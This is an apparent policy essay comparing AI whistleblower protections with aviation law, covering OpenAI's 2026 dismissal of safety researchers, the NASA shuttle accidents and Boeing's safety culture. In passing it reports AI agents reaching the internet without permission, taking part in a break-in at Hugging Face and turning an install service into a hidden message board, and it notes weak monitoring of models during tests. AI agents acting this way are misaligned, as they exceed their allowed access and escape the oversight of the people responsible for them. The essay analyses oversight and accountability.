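Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. This works fairly well in aviation, where FAA rules cover almost everything that could bring down an aircraft. But an AI engineer who thinks a new model could help someone make a biological weapon may find that no federal rule prohibits releasing it, so she would have no violation to point to if her employer fired her for objecting.

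The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only for government employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protection for private-sector workers generally covers only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud.

Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a letter from members of Congress that cites The New York Times. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Something the employees were worried about did go wrong, but no federal law set a standard for monitoring models during tests.

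### What the laws and the main bill cover

| Law | Who can use it? | What must they report? | Who may receive the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem |
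| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, and some independent contractors | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, former employees, contractors and others with a work connection | A breach of the AI Act or certain other EU laws | The company's own channel and public authorities; the public in limited cases |
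| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | AI companies' workers | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Managers, federal officials and Congress |
| AIR21, for comparison | Employees of airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their contractors | A breach of aviation safety law | The employer and the federal government |

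California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A warning about a chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to kill themselves would not meet that threshold, because each death would be a separate incident. In aviation, the same threshold would exclude a warning about a fault that could crash a 40-seat airliner. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so she doesn't have to wait for a disaster or turn out to be right.

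SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, even when the danger falls below this threshold. Sayidali and colleagues omit this protection when they write that the law covers safety disclosures only above the threshold. Large developers have to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so if OpenAI promised to run a certain test before using a model internally and then skipped it, an employee on the safety team could report this without showing that anyone might die.

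The restriction to certain employees is harder to defend. Earlier drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on severe risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Under a similar aviation law, John Barnett, whose job at Boeing was to find defects, would probably be covered, but Ed Pierson, a production manager, might not be. At an AI developer, the person who notices that agents have reached the internet may be an engineer who looks after the servers, who might not be covered either.

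"Illusion" is too strong, though, because an older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the government or a manager. It would cover the server engineer if she reported a violation of SB 53. She is unprotected when the danger breaks no law, which is the gap the 2024 letter criticized.

SB 53 also makes it easier for employees to prove their cases, because it applies the same standard of proof as AIR21 to the reports it protects. This matters when the reason for a dismissal is disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide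 an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The scope of New York's law suits AI better. It covers every industry and protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger, even if no law has been broken, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. But it is a New York employment law, and most of the leading American developers are headquartered in California.

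The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. The directive protects only reports of breaches, but the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who thinks her company is ignoring such a risk can therefore usually report it as a breach, much as an airline mechanic can report a safety problem as a violation of FAA rules. The AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act, has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel too, but if she were fired for it, European employment law would probably not get her job back.

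### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger, a standard that already applies to federal employees. A researcher who tells an official that a named model can get out of its test environment, and explains how, would probably meet that standard, but a warning that AI might one day be dangerous is not specific enough. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic.

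The bill would also stop companies from making employees agree in advance to take disputes to private arbitration, out of public view. Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far, though they think it doesn't address some of the pressures that keep AI employees quiet. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so it was the proposal's best chance of becoming law. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July, and negotiators released a combined text on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee (2026)). Both chambers must still pass the final bill, and the whistleblower amendment will protect employees only if it remains in that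 bill and the bill becomes law.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang was a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, and Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

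The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to the company's safety committees. They denied dealing with outsiders in any way that went beyond their jobs. They also denied leaking concerns to The Information, a news site, which had reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor. Each of them gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, said the company told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
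- Balesni was working on a commitment by several companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible to people. He said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang said OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she said, and IT had not removed it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

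The letter also describes internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time" (Bot Mutiny). If so, Korbak may have had no settled rule to follow.

OpenAI answered the next day that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026)). It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and an internal memo praised the three for their work. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but did not directly answer questions about which policies the researchers had broken.

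Constantin writes that, according to reports later in October, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Many people turn this setting on for ordinary privacy, so it is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Because the messages were set to disappear, both sides may be unable to prove what they contained.

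The public does not know what information the researchers shared, whether a manager had approved the disclosure, or whether it concerned a danger. Bloomberg reported that some of the information related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (Nolan). That could mean a weakness in how the company monitors its agents, which an evaluator would need to know about, or something a hacker or competitor could exploit. No outside body is known to have reviewed the evidence. Employers often have good reasons to say little about a dismissal, but OpenAI has publicly accused three named people of misconduct without saying what they did, which may harm their careers.

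OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of its researchers. *OpenAI #8*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog from that year, discusses the dismissal. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for raising concerns internally. In both cases, the employees and the company disagreed about what counted as sensitive, and the company's view prevailed.

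Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the 2026 dismissals "outrageous" and wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to Constantin, they complained in the letter that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring when it replied to an earlier inquiry.

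An employee can't enforce such a promise as easily as a law, and it would leave OpenAI to decide who counts as a whistleblower.

### Would any of these laws protect telling METR?

Suppose an OpenAI safety researcher tells METR, without permission, that the company can't properly monitor a new model, and OpenAI fires her for it. SB 53 probably covers someone with her job, and the danger might be serious enough to qualify if the model is good at hacking. But SB 53 protects disclosures only to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it wouldn't protect her disclosure to METR, a private organisation. The proposed federal Act would make it easier to show that the danger qualified, but it wouldn't protect a disclosure to METR either.

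A statute copied from AIR21 would do the least to help an OpenAI employee who raises a safety concern. It would also require her report to be about a violation of the law, and hardly any federal AI law applies to OpenAI.

Soon after the dismissals, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, likewise wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the researchers until more facts came out.

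The researchers might have a better case based on what they told their own managers. If one of them warned a manager about a danger that met SB 53's threshold, and that warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. It would presumably cite the alleged policy breaches. It is unclear whether any of the three gave such a warning.

The hypothetical researcher would be much safer if she gave the same facts to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the time of the dismissals. Oddly, the law protects her if she explains a monitoring failure to a state lawyer, who may need an expert to interpret it, but not if she explains it to experts OpenAI invited in.

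Some European laws give workers more protection. The EU directive protects public disclosure in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent, and its preamble counts telling a civil society organisation as public disclosure. British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. It sometimes lets them tell an outsider, for instance when they have already told their employer. A tribunal then decides whether telling the outsider was reasonable, considering who the outsider was, how serious the problem was and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence to someone else.

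### Should the law protect it?

There are good reasons to side with Bullock. Anyone can found an organisation and say it works on AI safety. Some groups have close ties to a developer's competitors, and few could keep a foreign intelligence service out of their computers. If employees could legally share secrets with any of these groups, developers would probably show the secrets to fewer employees, making it harder for their own safety staff to do their jobs.

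Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that companies left to police themselves share what they want and hide the rest. On 12 September, Altman called it "a great idea" to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 29 September, OpenAI signed the White House accord, which calls for an external auditor or evaluator. Two days later it dismissed three people, reportedly for sharing information with an outside safety group. Turner, Scorah and Koch also argue that OpenAI has a poor record of telling the public about its agents' attacks. It disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

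The three help AI whistleblowers or have worked at a frontier developer, so they are hardly neutral, but the delays they describe are real. Their evidence is a strong reason not to give OpenAI the final say over what outsiders learn, but a weaker reason to let each employee choose which outsiders to tell.

A law could compromise between the two sides by specifying which outsiders employees can warn. A government agency could approve evaluators that meet standards for security, expertise and independence, and employees could then warn them in confidence about a substantial and specific danger. The evaluators would have to keep trade secrets confidential but could pass the warning on to the government. METR might qualify, but a group funded by a rival company would not. Developers would also know in advance who could receive their information.

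The developer should not choose who is on the list of those who can receive warnings. If only evaluators under contract could receive them, a company could remove an inconvenient evaluator by ending its contract. The dismissed researchers feared something similar, writing that their dismissals might be used to justify ending OpenAI's work with METR or narrowing METR's access. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

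### What an AI law has to settle

AIR21 contains little about trade secrets, because a mechanic who reports a skipped inspection tells the FAA nothing useful to a rival airline. An AI researcher may be unable to explain a danger without describing how a model works. Federal law already lets people give trade secrets to the government in confidence without being liable, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If Congress protects warnings about dangers that are still legal, it needs to extend this immunity to those warnings. Otherwise a company might be able to sue an employee for revealing trade secrets in a warning, even if it could not fire her for giving it.

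Some technical details are dangerous for anyone to have, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. The law could require employees to leave these out of a first report and share them only if the agency asks, through a secure channel. But it should not punish honest mistakes about what to leave out, or cautious people will report nothing.

Equity needs its own rules too. AIR21's main financial remedy is back pay, but an AI researcher's shares can be worth far more than her salary. Employees of private companies can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges it, so a company could punish a critic by leaving her out of a sale. A statute should treat that as retaliation. It also has to set rules for valuing shares that an employee would have received if she had stayed. If she loses shares worth $1 million and their price doubles during the four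 years it takes her to win her case, a court that uses the old price will award her only half of what the shares are worth by then.

Sayidali and colleagues note that the defence-bill version of Grassley's proposal would cover AI companies' contractors, as AIR21 covers those of airlines. But METR, an outside evaluator, took no fee for its 2026 work at Anthropic, so its staff might not count as contractors. A developer can also retaliate against an evaluator by refusing to let it back in. To prevent that, a law would have to protect the evaluator's access as well as its employees' jobs.

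Finally, someone competent has to receive the warning. Sam Salehpour could take his concerns about the 787 to an agency that employs aircraft engineers and can order inspections. An American AI researcher can go to California's attorney general, whose office can sue but was not set up to judge whether a model is adequately monitored, or to federal officials who may have no power to act. The EU's AI Office is better suited to receive her warning because it has technical staff and can demand information from developers. Until the US has something similar, Congress could at least name one federal office to receive these warnings and require it to have people on call who can understand them. Even OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged the agents' message board in June, and an official with less expertise would probably do no better.

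## Can outsiders judge and change a company's safety culture?

A law that protects employees who give warnings cannot make their managers take the warnings seriously. Whether managers do depends largely on safety culture. Much of what researchers know about how safety cultures fail comes from studying NASA, which lost two space shuttles 17 years apart for similar reasons.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

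On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas inside one of its booster rockets. NASA had known for years that gas was damaging these seals. In the National Archives, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. She had expected to find that "amoral, calculating managers" had broken the rules, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

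The original design allowed for no damage to the seals. When engineers first found some, they analysed it, decided the joint could tolerate it and let the shuttle fly again. After later flights, they compared new damage with what they had already accepted. If it was a little worse but the shuttle had returned safely, they accepted that too. Vaughan (2015) calls this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996.

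In January 1985 a space shuttle flew after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, and gas got past the first seal and reached the backup. Engineers realised they needed to know how low temperatures affected the seals. But NASA thought Florida was unlikely to get that cold again, so it gave testing this a low priority.

A year later, forecasters predicted another very cold launch morning. In a conference call with NASA the night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but they could not prove their case without the missing tests. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but this time they had to show that it was unsafe. A NASA manager asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation in a vote that excluded their engineers. When NASA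 asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke, and the shuttle launched the next morning at 36°F (2°C).

The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) rejects the comparison because someone playing Russian roulette knows he might die, whereas NASA's staff judged one launch at a time and thought each was safe. If that is right, an auditor who looked only for broken rules would have missed most of what was wrong at NASA.

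### Why the lesson did not last

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam fell off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. The damaged wing failed when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, and seven more astronauts died.

Foam was never supposed to hit the shuttle, but it had done so often enough that NASA treated the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this strike a lower status than similar ones and postponed the deadline for a fix until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's last. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of its wing. Managers wanted them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but this was hard to show without having the pictures already.

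The board gave several reasons for NASA's failure to learn. Shuttles had flown 87 missions since Challenger without a major accident, and NASA had made so many changes that people believed it had solved the problem. But managers later undid some of the changes and cut safety staff to save money. The remaining safety staff depended on the shuttle programme they were meant to check. The programme was also under pressure to meet a deadline for the International Space Station.

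Vaughan worked on the board's investigation and largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The chapter is therefore not independent support for her theory. But NASA's own records show the lower status and the postponed deadline, so those facts don't depend on her theory.

Outsiders had correctly identified many of these problems before the Columbia accident. In 1990 Congress's auditors wrote that NASA lacked "an independent and effective safety organization", partly because safety offices got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. NASA never centralised the funding. In 1999 a review team that NASA had set up warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk. Outside reviewers did not always recognise the risks, though. In 1996 NASA's safety advisory panel concluded that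 handing more of the shuttle's operation to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks.

NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this did not reflect reality.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that accidents are bound to happen in some systems, however careful the staff. His argument, known as normal accident theory, concerns systems in which parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw and trouble spreads faster than people can understand it. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complicated.

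Other researchers study "high-reliability" organisations, which run dangerous technology and rarely have serious accidents. The Columbia board's main example was the US Navy's nuclear programme, which by 2003 had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The programme's leaders ask for dissenting opinions, and if nobody dissents, managers have to look for weaknesses themselves. The people responsible for technical safety requirements do not work for the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The programme had also taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the Challenger accident, while NASA did not use its own accidents to train new engineers.

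The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch. It put the failure rate for those rockets at 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The rockets and missions may have differed in other ways, so the checks probably do not explain the whole gap.

Both theories are hard to prove wrong. Perrow's supporters can say that a safe organisation has been lucky so far, and his critics can say that any organisation that has an accident was not reliable enough. The board used both theories. It looked for the Navy's habits at NASA, and it took Perrow's argument as a reason not to judge safety by the number of safeguards. OpenAI's agents turned a service for installing software into a message board, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind.

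### One hazard in a safety management system

Regulators can require a company to have a safety management system, even though they cannot order it to have a good culture. Such a system is a formal process for finding hazards, rating how risky they are, fixing them and checking that the fixes work. The FAA defines a hazard as something that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an incident or accident.

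Suppose an analyst notices that helicopters keep coming close to airliners near an airport. She estimates how likely a collision is and how many people it could kill. Managers decide the risk is too high and move the helicopter route. A few months later she counts the close encounters again. If there are as many as before, the managers have to try something else.

Before the January 2025 collision near Washington, the FAA failed to act on data showing more than 15,000 near misses there in three years, according to Transportation Today's *Democratic senators reintroduce legislation strengthening FAA’s safety management system* (2026). Democratic senators want independent experts to review the FAA's own safety management system, which seems sensible because the agency judges other organizations' systems.

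Until 2024, the FAA required only airlines to have safety management systems. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to charter operators, air tour companies and manufacturers that both design and build an aircraft, engine or propeller. The rule took effect in May 2024, but aircraft manufacturers have until 2027 to comply, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Companies must also adopt a code of ethics stating that safety is their highest priority, though this is hard to enforce.

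Boeing's experience shows that a formal safety system reveals little about a company's safety culture if it exists mainly on paper. In 2009, Boeing told the FAA that it expected the benefits of such a system to be "small". It later set one up voluntarily, and the FAA accepted it in 2020. In 2024, outside experts reported that many employees did not know what the system was for.

### What the experts found at Boeing

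FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, draws on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, each lasting at least an hour. Congress ordered the study after the 737 MAX crashes.

The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had an internal reporting channel called Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to take concerns to their managers. The panel could not establish whether anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. A manager who decided an employee's pay could also be the one investigating her report. Employees who filed reports did not always learn the outcome.

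Boeing had made some progress by reorganising the unit that certifies aircraft for the FAA. This made retaliation against the unit's members harder, though still possible through decisions on pay and furloughs. But when the panel asked for measurements showing that reforms to the unit had worked, Boeing provided none. Boeing replied that there was "more work to do" (Koenig (2024), in *Boeing safety ‘disconnect’ ripped in scathing report*).

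The panel relied mainly on qualitative methods and did not report what share of interviewees feared retaliation. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more cautious. The panel had also signed confidentiality agreements, so readers cannot see the company documents behind its findings. Even so, its 250 long interviews at every level of Boeing are far better evidence of the company's culture than anything outsiders have published about an AI developer's.

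The panel found from Boeing's public statement to shareholders that product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus award for 2022. Any company can say that safety comes first, so it is worth checking how much its managers' pay depends on safety.

### Has Boeing changed since?

In January 2024, while the expert panel was finishing its work, part of the side of a 737 MAX blew out in flight because workers had apparently not replaced four bolts. Boeing's finance chief said its leaders now "got it". Javier de Luis, a panel member whose sister died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, replied that he would have expected them to get it five years earlier (Versprille (2024), in *Boeing’s mid-air blowout no surprise considering company’s safety culture*).

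After the blowout, the FAA limited production of the MAX and demanded a plan for improvement. By the end of May, Boeing had accepted all the recommendations the panel made to it, according to the FAA's head at the time (Fortune, 2024). The FAA had more power over Boeing than the 1990 auditors had over NASA, because Boeing needed the FAA's permission to increase production.

By 2026, Boeing said it had made Speak Up more confidential and separated it further from employees' own managers. It also said that reports had nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, which it attributed to growing trust. Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026) reports that 79% of employees said they were proud to work there, up 12 percentage points from the previous survey.

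The increase in reports is better evidence than pride in the company, because it followed changes that employees had good reason to want. Some of the increase could still come from training or from more problems in the factories. Pride is a poor measure of safety culture, since people can be proud of a company and still be afraid to contradict their boss. Boeing could repeat the question about fear of retaliation from its earlier surveys of the staff who certify aircraft, and publish the answers. The FAA said in September 2024 that it was tracking each of the panel's 53 recommendations. Its records of which ones Boeing has completed, and whether they worked, would be more convincing than Boeing's own figures.

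### What outsiders know about AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a regular outside assessment of AI developers' safety practices. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

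The experts did praise Anthropic for its comparatively detailed safety framework and its commitment to outside audits. They praised OpenAI for its strong external testing and its regular reports on people who misused its models. They also credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover misalignment and models used inside the company, and Meta with offering rewards for finding flaws that could lead to catastrophe.

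The Future of Life Institute's index mostly assesses companies' policies and published documents. It also has an indicator for whether employees feel safe reporting concerns, but the institute relies mainly on public information and a questionnaire that only five of the companies answered. The institute admits that this approach may undervalue safety culture and that it cannot verify what companies say. It also assesses whether companies answered the questionnaire and whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but neither shows how a company treats an engineer who brings bad news.

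A company's culture can differ from its policy. The experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

OpenAI is a more troubling example because it ranked first in the index's risk assessment category. In late May, before the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The experts had no way of knowing this, and the break-in at Hugging Face came a few weeks later. The grade may have been fair on the public evidence, but readers could learn little from it about how the company would handle a warning.

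Letters from staff can reveal concerns that a company would rather keep private. The "right to warn" letter of 2024 showed that some insiders distrusted the existing channels for raising concerns, but not how many of their colleagues agreed. A lack of letters is even weaker evidence of what staff think, because restrictive contracts or dismissals like those at OpenAI can keep people quiet.

Resignations are harder to interpret, since people also leave because they want more money, have an offer from a rival or are tired. One departure is weak evidence unless the person explains it. If most of a safety team left within a few months and gave similar reasons, the evidence would be much stronger. An outsider would also need to know how many people normally leave, and companies rarely publish that.

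Delays in disclosing incidents, such as those at OpenAI and Google in 2026, are easier to check because they have dates. But a delay can mean that a company hid an incident, had not noticed it or was still investigating, and each of these needs a different remedy. Developers should therefore publish the date each incident happened, the date staff first noticed it and the date they told the people affected.

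### Which warning signs are public?

Several of the signs that Vaughan and the Columbia board identified could appear at an AI developer, but outsiders could find only some of them in public records.

| Warning sign | What happened at NASA | What outsiders can check at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits loosen over time | Engineers accepted worse and worse seal damage | Changes between versions of a published safety framework |
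| Repeated trouble becomes routine | Managers treated foam strikes as maintenance | Only incidents that someone has disclosed |
| Past success counts as proof of safety | Shuttles had always come home with damaged seals | The reasoning in published risk reports |
| Staff have to prove that something is dangerous | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that cold was unsafe | Almost nothing without emails or minutes |
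| Warnings do not reach the top | Doubts about the foam analysis dropped out of briefings | Little, unless an investigator or whistleblower reveals it |
| Safety staff depend on the people they check | The shuttle programme had power over its own safety staff | Sometimes the formal structure, but seldom how it works in practice |

The clearest public sign is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds, according to the index's experts. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the companies retreated before governments had a durable alternative in place.

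Vaughan described something slightly different. NASA's engineers loosened their limits because earlier flights had survived, and they hardly noticed the overall change. The AI developers changed written promises, and a company may honestly believe that pausing alone would only help a less careful rival. A closer parallel would be a developer that raised its limit for unauthorised actions by agents because earlier ones had hurt nobody. Outsiders could spot this if developers had to publish every change to their safety limits, with the reason and any incidents that influenced it.

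OpenAI's handling of its agents before the Hugging Face break-in looks more like NASA's, because testing continued or resumed after each early warning. But if the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board, as OpenAI says, the case would fit another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", in which the layers of an organisation keep people from learning what others know. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator would have to ask the on-call staff whether they had seen similar behaviour so often that it no longer worried them.

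Anthropic compares well with NASA in one respect. NASA looked at foam strikes and damaged seals one at a time, so nobody recognised the trend. Anthropic reviewed its models' unintended actions on real websites together and acted on what they had in common. This one good decision doesn't prove that Anthropic has a good safety culture.

Staff surveys could fill some of the gaps in the table. The Boeing panel recommended that the company bring in outside professionals to assess its safety culture, and one such team could survey every frontier developer. It could ask employees whether they had seen managers dismiss a safety concern and whether they would expect to suffer for raising one. Safety teams are small, so the surveyors would have to combine some groups' answers to keep respondents anonymous. The surveyors should choose the questions and publish the results, rather than leaving either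 to the companies. If the survey were voluntary, the developers whose staff were most afraid to raise concerns would have the strongest reason to refuse.

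## What powers does a safety regulator need?

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a company's safety culture is weak, but they need power over the company to make it change. The FAA has several kinds of power over Boeing and has used all of them since 2019.

### From asking questions to grounding aircraft

In rising order of force, the FAA can:

- inspect a manufacturer's factories and records, and subpoena documents or witnesses;
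- fine a company that breaks its rules;
- limit how many aircraft a manufacturer builds;
- take back safety checks that it had delegated to the manufacturer's own staff;
- ground aircraft, which means ordering airlines not to fly them until someone has dealt with the danger.

The FAA can order an emergency grounding that takes effect immediately, before it knows exactly what went wrong. But a grounding strands passengers and costs airlines money, so regulators hesitate to order one. In March 2019 China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The next day the FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one a day later, after most other regulators had acted. The milder powers matter because a regulator can use them earlier and on less evidence.

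### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door-sized panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use as an extra emergency exit. Nobody was in the seat beside the hole, and all 177 people on board survived, eight with minor injuries.

The NTSB found that Boeing workers had opened the plug in the factory so that others could repair damaged rivets, then closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it. Boeing's procedures required a record whenever someone removed a part. Nobody made this record, which would have led to an inspection. Only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had ever opened a plug, and that person was on holiday. The board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow the procedure.

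The board also named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause. Audits had found problems with the same procedure for about ten years, but the FAA had not noticed the pattern or made Boeing fix the underlying cause. The board told the FAA to keep its audit records on Boeing for longer than five years, so that inspectors could spot recurring problems. In June 2024 the FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, told senators that it had been "too hands-off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork. The FAA already had every power on the list above, so more powers would not have prevented this accident.

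The day after the blowout, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same kind. It let them fly again about three weeks later, once airlines had inspected them. It also barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAXs a month. In October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines, it raised the limit to 42.

The FAA did not propose a fine until September 2025, when it sought $3.1 million from Boeing for hundreds of violations around the time of the accident. In one, according to the agency, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague, who made safety findings on the FAA's behalf, to approve a MAX that did not meet the requirements so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The FAA said the proposed fine was the largest the law allowed, but it equaled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue.

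The production limit was a better tool, although it had little effect at first because factory problems and a strike kept output below 38 aircraft a month for much of 2024 anyway. But airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery, so Boeing needed to build more, and it could not exceed the limit until it had satisfied the FAA. Unlike a fine, which a company can pay and then carry on as before, a limit stays in place until the regulator is convinced that something has changed.

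### What did the criminal case deter?

Deceiving the FAA can be a crime, and in January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the agency about the 737 MAX's MCAS software. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its safeguards against fraud and paid $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines and the crash victims' families. The fine was $243.6 million, which was Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. If a company risks losing only what it gains by cheating, and might not get caught, cheating is still profitable on average.

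The agreement was two days from expiring when the door plug blew out. In May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of the same size and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected this deal in December 2024, partly because it gave the court too small a role in overseeing Boeing and partly because it included a diversity requirement for choosing the monitor.

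In 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors agreed to drop the case. Boeing promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality. It did not have to plead guilty, and it would hire a compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor, who had earlier written that Boeing's offence might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", dismissed the case in November 2025. He said the deal did not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers, but he could not block it just because he disagreed with the prosecutors. Relatives of the victims appealed. In 2022, a jury had acquitted the only individual to stand trial, the former Boeing pilot Mark Forkner.

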